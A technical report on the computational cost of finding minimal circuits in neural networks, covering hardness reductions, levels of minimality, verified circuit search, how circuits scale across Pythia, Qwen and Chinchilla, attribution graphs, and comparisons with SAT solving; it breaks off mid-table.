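Exact search can become infeasible for larger circuits. A circuit of 1,000 neurons is large enough to encode a 44-clique (44 vertices that are all connected to each other), which takes 992 neurons. Finding one in a graph of 1,000 vertices by brute force could mean checking about 10^77 sets of 44 vertices, and no known algorithm avoids this kind of combinatorial growth on every graph.

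We can say how fast the difficulty must grow by assuming the exponential time hypothesis. This is the conjecture that solving logical satisfiability problems whose clauses have three terms takes time exponential in the number of variables. It implies that no algorithm solves clique in time f(k) · n^g(k) if g(k) grows more slowly than k. The bound carries over to circuits as follows:

1. Suppose that an algorithm could find a circuit of u neurons in a network of N neurons in time f(u) · N^g(u), where g(u) grows more slowly than √u.
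2. Given a graph with n vertices, the reduction produces a network with at most n^2 neurons and asks for a circuit of u = k(k+1)/2 + 2 neurons. For large k, √u is about 0.7k.
3. The algorithm would then solve clique in time f(u) · n^(2g(u)).
4. Since g(u) grows more slowly than √u, and √u is proportional to k, the exponent 2g(u) would grow more slowly than k. The hypothesis rules this out.

The exponent of N must therefore grow at least in proportion to √u. The best known guarantee comes from trying every set, which gives an exponent of about u. The reduction does not rule out a much faster algorithm with an exponent near √u, which would be about 5 instead of 26, or 32 instead of 1,000. But the proof does not determine the constant that multiplies √u, so it gives no minimum number of steps for any particular circuit.

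The gap nearly closes for the ablation problem, which asks for a few neurons whose removal changes the output. The reduction for this problem turns a k-clique into a set of exactly k neurons, so 26 neurons can encode a 26-clique rather than only a 6-clique. By the same argument, the exponent must grow in proportion to k, so no algorithm can improve on trying every set by more than a constant factor in the exponent. Finding a small set that breaks a behaviour may therefore become hard at smaller sizes than finding a small set that produces it.

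### Four meanings of "minimal"

An algorithm can need far less computation if it guarantees something weaker than the smallest possible circuit. Hadad and colleagues arrange such guarantees in four levels and illustrate them with a toy network of six units. Unit 1 computes the right answer, units 2 and 3 cancel each other, units 4 and 5 do too, and unit 6 does nothing.

| Guarantee | What it requires of a circuit that passes the test | Example in the toy network | Evaluations to find one among n units |
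|---|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some known unit makes it fail | all six units | about log₂ n |
| locally minimal | removing any single unit makes it fail | units 1, 2 and 3 | up to about n²/2 |
| subset-minimal | no smaller part of it passes | units 2 and 4 | n, if the test is monotone |
| cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit anywhere in the network passes | unit 1 | no general method known that avoids an exponential number |

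Units 1, 2 and 3 form a locally minimal circuit because removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but if units 2 and 3 are removed together, unit 1 still works alone. Units 1 to 5 are also locally minimal, although Hadad and colleagues use them as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. The whole network is a better example, because removing unit 1 breaks it and removing unit 6 does not.

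For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the first guarantee takes about 8 evaluations, the second (local minimality) takes up to 10,440, and the third takes 144 if the test is monotone. For 32,923 edges, local minimality could take 5.4 × 10^8 evaluations, or about a month on one accelerator. These counts are all within the budget of 10^12 evaluations, and only the fourth guarantee exceeds it.

Published claims that a circuit is minimal usually refer to weaker forms of minimality. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that recover formulas from data, removes a circuit's components one at a time. It calls the circuit minimal if every such removal puts performance at least a set amount below the full model's. This is a form of local minimality, so removing two components together could still leave a smaller circuit that performs well enough.

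Wang and colleagues required that each head matter once certain others are removed, a criterion that matches none of the four levels. The 26-head circuit meets it but is not subset-minimal at its own tolerance of 0.46, because the naive circuit, a smaller subset of its heads, also meets that tolerance.

### Proving that a circuit is the smallest

To reach the fourth level, Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest set that contains at least one unit from every blocking set. This set is a minimum circuit because, with a monotone test, a circuit passes exactly when it contains a unit from every blocking set. If a circuit fails, the units outside it form a blocking set, and the circuit contains none of them. Conversely, if a circuit contains no unit from some blocking set, it lies within the units that remain when that set is removed. Those remaining units fail the test, so, because the test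 is monotone, the circuit fails too.

The algorithm first lists only the small blocking sets, which gives a lower bound on the size of the minimum circuit. If the set it finds does not pass the test, it lists larger blocking sets and tries again.

Each test is a proof produced by a verification program. Hadad and colleagues used two versions of the test. One covers small changes to the input image, and the other keeps the image fixed and covers a range of replacement values for the units outside the circuit.

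They applied both to four small vision networks, using the simple method that tries to delete each unit once. The table gives the average circuit size and running time.

| Network's task | Units | Proof over input changes | Proof over replacement values |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 15.8 units, 10 minutes | 17.0 units, 12 minutes |
| recognising traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 29.6 units, 17 minutes | 34.3 units, 48 minutes |
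| recognising objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 19.2 units, 50 minutes | 65.6 units, 90 minutes |
| guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 6.8 units, 3 minutes | 5.4 units, 3 minutes |

A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. One table gives the digit network 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34, the number also used in testing for the minimum. The two kinds of proof used different tolerances, so their circuit sizes are not directly comparable.

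Many of these circuits are large relative to the network. The photograph circuits that tolerate a range of replacement values keep 91% of the filters, and the traffic sign circuits keep 71%. Stricter tests also produce larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues widened the range of input changes for the digit network from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, or 85% of the network. If a circuit is small when tested on a handful of examples, a circuit that matches the model over a continuous range may therefore need to be much larger.

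The proofs are also too slow for exhaustive search, even on a small network. The digit network has only 10,479 weights, but finding a circuit by deleting neurons took about 18 seconds per deletion tested. At that rate, proving or disproving the faithfulness of all 2^34 possible circuits would take nearly 10,000 years. Running all of them on 100 images, without proofs, would take about 4 × 10^16 operations, or six minutes on one accelerator at full speed.

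Hadad and colleagues searched for minimum circuits only in the digit network, on 50 images one at a time, and stopped at blocking sets of three neurons. There are 6,579 such sets of one to three among 34 neurons. With a limit of 30 seconds per proof and 14 proofs running at once, testing them all would take up to about four hours per image. Allowing sets of four would raise the total to 52,955 and the maximum time to more than a day.

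No circuit found was smaller than the lower bound. In some runs, the smallest set that touched every listed blocking set also passed the test, so it was a proven minimum. In others, the smallest circuit found was larger than the bound, so the minimum size is somewhere between the two. These results exclude one case in which the test was so lenient that the empty circuit passed.

### From the digit network to GPT-2 small

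GPT-2 small has about 12,000 times as many weights as the digit network. According to Hadad and colleagues, the best verification programs can handle some vision models with millions of weights, but transformers remain a major challenge. Language also lacks an obvious counterpart to a small change in an image, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. A prompt consists of separate tokens, and changing one may change the right answer.

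The blocking-set algorithm could use ordinary evaluations instead of proofs. In GPT-2 small, there are 497,784 ways to remove up to three of the 144 heads, and one accelerator could test them all in about 40 minutes. Testing all removals of up to five heads would take about a month.

However, the result would not be a valid lower bound, because the usual tests for language models are not monotone. Removing a few heads might break the behaviour even if those heads do not form a true blocking set.

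Any test can be made monotone by letting a circuit pass whenever some part of it passes. This doesn't change the size of the minimum circuit, but testing a large circuit then requires searching through its parts, which is the original problem.

Redundancy would be another obstacle, even with a monotone test. The three name movers have backups, so a search that removed at most three heads at a time would probably not identify them as a blocking set. If the three name movers and their eight backups formed one minimal blocking set, the search would have to try removing sets of 11 heads to find it.

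The branching search described earlier takes about d^k branches to find a circuit of k heads, where d is the size of the largest minimal blocking set, and each branch needs up to 144 evaluations. For a circuit of 13 heads, the search stays within 10^12 evaluations only if d is at most 5. With d = 11, it would need about 3 × 10^13 branches and exceed that limit more than a thousandfold. Measuring the sizes of the minimal blocking sets would therefore help more in judging whether an exact search is feasible than counting the circuit's heads again.

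### Complete enumeration and certified stability

Complete enumeration is possible in networks even smaller than the digit network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed every circuit in tiny perceptrons that compute simple logical functions. One of these perceptrons outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It is fully connected, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it has 18 connections and only 262,144 subsets of connections.

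Many circuits reproduced the network's output perfectly, and a single circuit often had several consistent interpretations. An exact algorithm that returns one minimum circuit would not reveal either of these facts. It would prove that no smaller circuit exists, but there could be others of the same size that work differently. To find out which mechanism the model uses, a researcher would need to list all the smallest circuits or add further requirements to the test.

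One certified method does work on GPT-2 small, but it certifies a circuit's stability rather than its size. A slightly different set of prompts can lead to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by repeatedly deleting a random share of the prompts and running an ordinary circuit-finding algorithm on the rest. An edge enters the final circuit only if it appears in a large enough majority of the results. If the results are too evenly split, the method makes no decision about the edge and leaves it out.

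The size of the majority determines how many changes to the prompts the decision can withstand. If each prompt has a probability p of being deleted and an edge needs more than a share τ of the votes, the decision holds for any r changes, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Adding, removing or replacing up to five prompts in total would then leave the decision about that edge unchanged. The guarantee is statistical, because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs, but the user can set the confidence level.

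For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG as the underlying algorithm. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than uncertified ones, with the same or higher accuracy. The method can work at this scale because it never searches through sets of edges. Its total computation is that of the underlying algorithm multiplied by the number of repetitions, and each repetition needs only a limited number of model runs and gradient computations.

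The guarantee covers only whether the underlying algorithm would choose the same edges again, so the circuit could still be larger than necessary. If the algorithm consistently keeps an edge that does nothing, the method will certify that edge. But the 80% reduction shows that the uncertified circuits contained many edges the behaviour did not need under the same test, so their sizes were loose upper bounds.

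## Whether circuits stay small as models and tasks grow

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and is tiny by current standards. In a larger model, a circuit search has more units to choose from. The circuit may also get bigger, either because a larger model uses more units for the same task or because people want to explain harder tasks.

Percentages can hide this growth. A circuit with 5% of 1,000 edges has 50 edges, while one with 1% of 100,000 edges has 1,000, or 20 times as many. The running time of an exact search depends on the number of edges, not the percentage.

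### How fast the number of units grows

The number of attention heads grows much more slowly than the number of weights, because larger models also have larger heads and layers. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* Chinchilla has 5,120 heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. That is only 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small, though it has about 565 times as many weights. The Pythia model with a billion weights has 128 heads, fewer than the 144 in the one with 160 million.

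The number of edges grows faster than the number of heads. If each unit (a head or an MLP layer) can send its output to every unit in later layers, a model with U units has roughly U²/2 edges, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the edges. Pythia-160m has 156 units and 11,467 edges. The same way of counting gives Chinchilla about 13 million edges, and counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately, as ACDC did for GPT-2 small, gives it about 40 million.

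### The same task in larger models

Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models with the same copying task, in which the model sees part of an earlier sequence again and must predict the next token. The circuit contained 30.9% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest. The approximate counts below are these shares multiplied by the number of edges in each model.

| Model | Heads | Edges in the model | Share kept | Edges kept | ACDC threshold τ | KL divergence |
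|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 48 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 409 | 0.0016 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.00063 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 384 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,546 | 0.00025 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 128 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 911 | 0.0016 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 384 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,256 | 0.00063 | 0.50 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share falls by a factor of 11 while the number of edges rises by a factor of 5.5. Pythia-1b doesn't follow either trend because it has so few attention heads.

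Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-410m have the same number of edges, but the circuit in Pythia-1.4b is smaller. However, Makou and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model, and the one for Pythia-1.4b was one step higher on their scale. They found that raising the threshold by one step shrinks a circuit by a factor of about two to three, so at the threshold used for Pythia-410m, the Pythia-1.4b circuit would probably have had between 4,500 and 6,800 edges.

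Two pairs of models do share a threshold. Pythia-1b has 7.6 times as many edges as Pythia-70m, and its circuit is 2.2 times as large. Pythia-1.4b has seven times as many edges as Pythia-160m, and its circuit is 1.6 times as large. In both pairs, the larger model's circuit also matches the full model less closely, so an equally close match would probably take even more edges. Circuits for this task therefore seem to grow with the model, though more slowly than the model's total number of edges.

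*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* held accuracy fixed instead. It ranked edges with EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, and looked for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, the number of heads and MLP layers in the circuit rose with model size on all four tasks. Its correlation with model size was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both the indirect object task and verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun's gender.

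These correlations show the direction of the trend but not how fast circuits grow. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so only the correlation of 0.9 would be significant at the 5% level. The averages also include checkpoints from before the models had learned the tasks, when a circuit means little.

A larger circuit can work the same way as a smaller one. In Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the indirect object circuits followed much the same steps, with some heads suppressing the repeated name and others copying the other name. The steps also stayed the same during training, even when individual heads changed roles. One head in Pythia-160m stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens of training, and other heads took over.

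Some of the growth in circuit size may come from the search methods. Makou and colleagues found that in Pythia models with more than 160 million weights, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. If a method ranks edges less accurately in larger models, it has to include more edges to reach the same score, so the circuits it finds could grow even if the minimum circuit stays the same size.

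Circuits from repeated searches also overlap less in larger models. Makou and colleagues compared circuits found using separate samples of the same kind of prompt. In Pythia-70m, about 80% of the edges in either of two circuits were in both, compared with 39% in Pythia-1.4b. This suggests that larger models have more interchangeable routes to the same answer, which would slow the branching search based on blocking sets.

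### Differences between model families

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that attention type matters more than model size. Pythia uses standard attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, always choosing the most damaging, and counted how many it took to cut the model's performance by 80%.

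| Model | Heads | Indirect object | Copying from a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the copying task, so its count for that task means little. The last column uses facts that every model in the family could recall. With a separate set of facts for each model, the count for Pythia-6.9B falls from 93 to 4, so the choice of facts can matter more than model size. The figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B is also uncertain, because the study's text gives eight removals but its table gives one.

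These numbers measure how easily a behaviour breaks, and a behaviour that breaks easily can still have a large circuit. If removing one head stops a model from recalling facts, every route to the answer may pass through that head, but each route could include a hundred other heads. If the test is monotone, every sufficient circuit must contain that head, so an exact search can include it from the start and look for the rest.

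The single head in Qwen2.5 may also be equivalent to more than one head in Pythia. In Qwen2.5-7B, 28 query heads in each layer share four sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects seven query heads. Venkatesh also notes that the two families differ in training data and other respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for the indirect object and factual tasks is in the first layer, which processes the raw tokens, so damage there can disrupt almost anything the model does. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) removed five random first-layer heads from another model, OLMo 1B, and its accuracy at continuing sequences such as days of the week fell by an average of 57.5 percentage points. Venkatesh's control for the indirect object task was a random middle-layer head, which does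 not rule out this kind of general damage.

Xu compared three models that each use about a billion weights per token on four tasks, including indirect object and greater-than. For each task, Xu selected typically 3 to 13 heads that attend to particular positions in the prompt, and tested the models without them. No two of the twelve combinations of model and task shared both the same main group of heads and a similar effect from removing it. On the indirect object task, the most important heads in Pythia 1B attend to the previous token, those in OLMo 1B attend to the repeated name, and those in OLMoE attend to the name the model should give.

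A circuit found in a small model may therefore be a poor guide to larger models from other families, even if it is a good one within its own family. The groups of 3 to 13 heads do not measure circuit size, because Xu's selection rules set the number of heads and the rest of the model stayed in place.

One of Xu's baselines conflicts with earlier results. Xu found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of indirect object prompts, but Wang and colleagues found that it did so in 99.3% of theirs. Xu's prompts follow a similar pattern, so the gap may come from some other difference between the tests.

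Xu also found that removing heads can improve a larger model's performance. On a task that gives the home cities of two people and asks for one of them, removing five heads from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%. A test based on accuracy is therefore not monotone in this model either.

### Tasks that small models cannot do

Lieberum and colleagues chose the task of answering multiple-choice exam questions by letter, which only the largest Chinchilla model they tested could do. That model, with 70 billion weights, chose the right letter 68% of the time. A version with seven billion weights scored 26%, about the same as guessing. It scored 32% when they judged it by the text of the answers, so it could pick out some correct answers but apparently could not match them to letters.

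The researchers measured how much each head and MLP layer directly raised the correct letter's score at the last token, averaged over 128 prompts. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers, less than 1% of the total) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers ran the model on one question but gave these 45 units the values they had on another, the model mostly gave the other question's answer.

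However, these 45 units perform only the last stage of the computation. The full model had already processed the other question and computed its answer before the researchers copied the values across. Further back, they found heads that carry the content of the correct answer to the last token, and many MLP layers that write information at the positions of the letters. They did not study how the model retrieves the facts. The whole circuit must therefore have more than 45 units, but nobody has counted them all.

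In the indirect object task, only five heads in GPT-2 small stood out for their direct effect on the output. The larger number in Chinchilla suggests that harder tasks in larger models have larger circuits, but the two studies used different cutoffs, and the model and the task changed together.

Some of the heads that choose the letter have query and key vectors of 128 numbers each, but three dimensions were enough to preserve their effect on ordinary questions. When the researchers relabelled the answers with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. So a small description that works well on a narrow set of prompts can miss part of what the heads do on a wider set.

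Addition is a simpler example of how widening a task may enlarge its circuit. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. For each type, Sun scored each of Gemma-2-2b's more than 79,000 edges by how much ablating that edge alone changed the model's performance.

The resulting rankings formed about five groups, such as those for problems with numbers of equal length and those for problems where the first number is longer. The number of groups depends on the correlation cutoff for putting two rankings in the same group. A cutoff of 0.4 gives only one group, and as the cutoff approaches 1, each type of problem becomes its own group. The types therefore share some edges but also seem to use different ones, so a circuit for all addition would probably be larger than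 a circuit for one type. Sun did not look for the smallest circuits, and the ones compared directly always had 200 components.

### Attribution graphs of a production model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces one token in response to one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Building a graph takes five steps:

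1. Researchers train a large set of features to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The set for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They run the prompt and record which features are active, about 235 per token.
3. They fix each head's attention at its value on this prompt and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
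4. They draw an edge from each active feature to every later one that it affects. The edge's weight is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection.
5. They remove the features and edges that have little influence on the output.

A 20-token prompt would activate about 4,700 features, which form 11 million pairs. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges.

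To decide what to remove, they scale the weights entering each node, ignoring signs, so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled weights, A² gives the influence along all paths of two edges, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. This sum takes account of every path without listing them one by one. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

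The table shows how the graph for one prompt, which asks for an acronym, shrinks as pruning gets more severe. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from other nodes in the graph rather than from error terms and removed nodes. The last column gives the number of subsets an exhaustive search would have to test.

| Nodes kept | Completeness | Subsets of the nodes |
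|---|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 | 1 × 10^71 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 2 × 10^41 |
| 55 | 0.70 | 4 × 10^16 |
| 27 | 0.58 | 1 × 10^8 |

The earlier budget of 10^12 evaluations is enough to test every subset of only the 27-node graph, which leaves out much of the computation. Testing a subset in the replacement model would be far faster than running Haiku, because the links between features are simple multiplications. One test of a 55-node graph would take about 3,000 operations, so one accelerator running at full speed could test every subset in about two weeks. The answer would be exact for the replacement model, which may not work the same way as Haiku.

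Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by changing features in both the replacement and the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Completeness is also a property of the graph, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that the 55 nodes would recover 70% of the model's performance with everything else ablated.

The graphs also leave out how heads decide where to attend, because the method fixes their attention in advance. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B but not how it had picked B. The heads that Lieberum and colleagues studied in Chinchilla perform this missing step. A graph can therefore look small because it omits the most important part of the computation.

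A model also needs fewer features for a single prompt than for a whole task. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition. Some may be unnecessary, but the total is far more than the few hundred nodes in a typical pruned graph.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples may therefore favour behaviours with unusually simple graphs. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library that builds such graphs for open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since reported replications and extensions of the method.

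### A projection for a model with 70 billion weights

The table uses Chinchilla's layout to show roughly what exhaustive search could cover in a large model. The number of heads comes from Lieberum and colleagues, and the rest is calculated. The neuron count assumes the common design in which each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which would be 32,768 per layer.

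Evaluating this model once takes about 565 times as much computation as evaluating GPT-2 small, so the hardware and time that allow 10^12 evaluations of GPT-2 small would allow only 1.8 × 10^9 of this model.

| Exhaustive search | Units in the model | Largest size with 10^12 evaluations | Largest size with 1.8 × 10^9 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| every set of k heads | 5,120 | k = 3 | k = 2 |
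| every set of k neurons | about 2.6 million | k = 1 | k = 1 |
| every set of k edges | about 40 million | k = 1 | k = 1 |
| every subset of a given set | any number | 39 units | 30 units |

The first limit hardly depends on the choice of Chinchilla, a model from 2022. With 10^12 evaluations, the largest searchable set has three heads in any model with about 2,200 to 18,000 heads. Many newer models divide each MLP layer into experts and use only a few for each token. OLMoE has 64 experts per MLP layer, so counting each expert as a unit would make the search larger.

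Searching for circuits would become much harder in larger models even if the circuits stayed the same size. GPT-2 small has about 10^18 possible sets of 13 heads, while a model with 5,120 heads has about 3 × 10^38.

Circuits probably grow with model size, and the two pairs of Pythia models with matching thresholds allow a rough guess at how much. If circuits for the copying task kept growing at the same rate relative to the model's number of edges, the circuit in a model of Chinchilla's size would have 8,000 to 23,000 edges, counting one edge per pair of units. That is 5 to 16 times as many as in Pythia-160m's circuit, but only about 0.1% of the model's edges, compared with 12.3% in Pythia-160m. This extrapolates from models with at most 1.4 billion weights, so the true number could fall well outside the range.

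Checking a known circuit remains much more practical. If someone found a 26-head circuit in a model of this size, 1,000 accelerators could run the full completeness test on 100 short prompts in four to five days. The 45 units that Lieberum and colleagues found have about 3.5 × 10^13 subsets, which is too many for a full test. But there are only 15,225 ways to remove up to three of them, and testing these on 100 prompts of 100 tokens would take the equivalent of two and a half days on one accelerator.

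## Whether the hardness results predict practice

The theorems of Adolfi and colleagues suggest a short argument that exact circuit discovery is hopeless on frontier models. Finding a small circuit is W[1]-hard, so a small circuit does not make the search quick, and frontier models have far too many units for a slow search. The conclusion follows only if three assumptions hold:

- Researchers want to solve the same problem that the theorems describe.
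- Trained networks are about as hard to search as the hardest networks of their size.
- Researchers need the smallest circuit, because a merely useful one would not do.

### Do heads and approximate answers make the problem easier?

The theorems are about perceptrons, where a circuit's size is its number of neurons, and they require the circuit to match the model's output exactly. Researchers who study language models usually count attention heads, edges or learned features instead, and they accept a circuit whose average score is close to the model's.

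Accepting approximate answers does not make the worst case easier. In the clique network used to prove the theorems, every circuit outputs either 0 or 1, and the whole network outputs 1. A circuit that comes within 0.9 of the network's output must therefore match it exactly. Averaging over a set of prompts does not make the worst case easier either, because the set can contain a single prompt.

Finding a small circuit can still be hard when its size is measured in attention heads, because the search can require finding a k-clique in a graph. A transformer could have one first-layer head for each vertex of the graph. Each head writes to its own place in the residual stream, a 1 on the original prompt and a 0 on the corrupted prompt. Later MLP layers, which are never ablated, count the edges whose endpoints both have a 1, and the model gives the right answer if there are at least k(k−1)/2 of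 them. If all but k heads are ablated by replacing their outputs with those from the corrupted prompt, the model gives the right answer exactly when the vertices of the remaining heads form a k-clique.

This encoding is more compact than the one that uses neurons, since 26 heads can encode a 26-clique but 26 neurons can encode only a 6-clique. Learned features behave like neurons in such constructions because each also depends on a weighted sum and a threshold.

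The problem in the theorems is therefore close enough to the one researchers face. But the theorems rely on networks with a clique wired in by hand, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them.

### Are trained networks worst cases?

Adolfi and colleagues analysed the worst case because researchers know little about the structure of trained networks. They accept that training might produce helpful structure, such as redundancy, and that general-purpose heuristics might then work well. But they think the evidence so far "speaks against this", since heuristics often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

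A heuristic can fail on an easy problem, so these failures are weaker evidence of hardness than they seem. In the six-unit toy network of Hadad and colleagues, deleting units one at a time misses the one-unit circuit, yet a program could quickly test all 64 subsets. The failures show that current heuristics are unreliable, but a better algorithm might still succeed on the same networks.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable in many practical cases. One example is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000 that made solvers faster by orders of magnitude. Solvers now handle many industrial formulas with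 tens of millions of variables and clauses.

Even so, some industrial formulas remain hard. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how solving time grows for 766 families of formulas from hardware verification. Each formula encodes whether a design can reach a bad state within K steps. The researchers ran a modern solver on each family for every K from 1 to 100. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, faster than linearly but still polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148, with 17 left unclassified. About a fifth of the families scale exponentially, in an application where SAT solvers are famous for their success.

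Researchers have spent decades looking for a parameter that separates easy formulas from hard ones. One candidate was treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. SAT is fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth, but many industrial formulas have large treewidth and are still easy. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, compared several parameters on about 7,000 formulas. On 1,180 industrial formulas, treewidth and the numbers of variables and clauses together explained only 5% of the variation in the logarithm of solving time. The best combination of parameters explained 29%, but on a smaller set of 420 formulas.

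Another candidate was community structure, the tendency of variables to form clusters with few links between them. It predicts solving time better in some studies but does not guarantee fast solving, since *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT stays NP-hard on formulas with good community structure. In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021), Li, Chung and colleagues found no known parameter that both gives a mathematical guarantee and tracks solving time for a large share of industrial formulas.

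Parameterizing by circuit size does not currently give a fixed-parameter algorithm for the central query, and nobody seems to have measured whether circuit size predicts how long an exact search takes on trained networks.

A more recent SAT parameter may be closer to meeting both. A solver can work through a formula in chunks and, after each chunk, keep only a summary of what it implies for the rest. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, call such a sequence of summaries a proofdoor. They prove that an unsatisfiable formula with a proofdoor has a proof of unsatisfiability whose size is at most proportional to

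n · 3^(w+s) · k · c.

Here n is the number of variables, k the number of chunks and c the largest number of clauses in a summary. The number w measures how interconnected each chunk is, and s is the number of clauses from the previous summary that each new clause depends on. The proof grows steeply only with w + s, so it is short if both stay small.

Zhang and colleagues found that solvers usually built up small proofdoors on the formula families that scaled linearly. On the exponential families, the sampled proofdoors grew exponentially. Scrambling a formula from a linear family made its proofdoors larger and the solver slower. Treewidth and community structure did not distinguish the linear families from the exponential ones.

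Proofdoors matter for circuits because a proof that a circuit is minimal is also a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. The formula encodes the claim "some circuit of at most 12 heads gives this output on this prompt", and if it is unsatisfiable, every circuit that gives this output has at least 13 heads. But the formula would be enormous, because running GPT-2 small on a 20-token prompt takes about 2.5 billion multiplications. Even with only one clause per multiplication, which is far too few, it would have more than 25 times as many clauses as a formula with tens of millions.

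SAT therefore shows that a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on many real inputs, but it doesn't show that circuit finding is easy on trained networks. Testing that would require a study like the one by Zhang and colleagues, using an exact circuit-finding algorithm on families of trained networks of increasing size. The closest existing evidence comes from Hadad and colleagues, who proved that some circuits in the digit network were minimum. That network was easier than the worst case, but it has only 34 neurons.

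### Why heuristics return circuits at all

ACDC and gradient methods take polynomial time, so we should not expect them to always find the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC returns interesting results because it is well suited to the easier problem of finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which may contain many units that do nothing.

Gradient methods can solve this easier problem too. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* ranked edges and kept the fewest top-ranked ones that recovered 80% of the model's performance. Removing the lowest-ranked of these edges takes the circuit below 80%, so the circuit is quasi-minimal. It may still contain hundreds of useless edges that were ranked higher.

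If heuristics find quasi-minimal circuits, their circuits should often contain surplus units and fail on inputs outside the sample. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from short programs, where the correct circuit is known, and these passed the tests that applied to them. The other four came from trained transformers, and researchers had found three of those by hand. Shi and colleagues used three strict tests:

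- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each score higher on about half of the prompts, with anything from 40% to 60% allowed.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is knocked out, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

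| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indirect object | 24% | fails | fails | fails |
| greater-than | 7% | fails | fails | fails |
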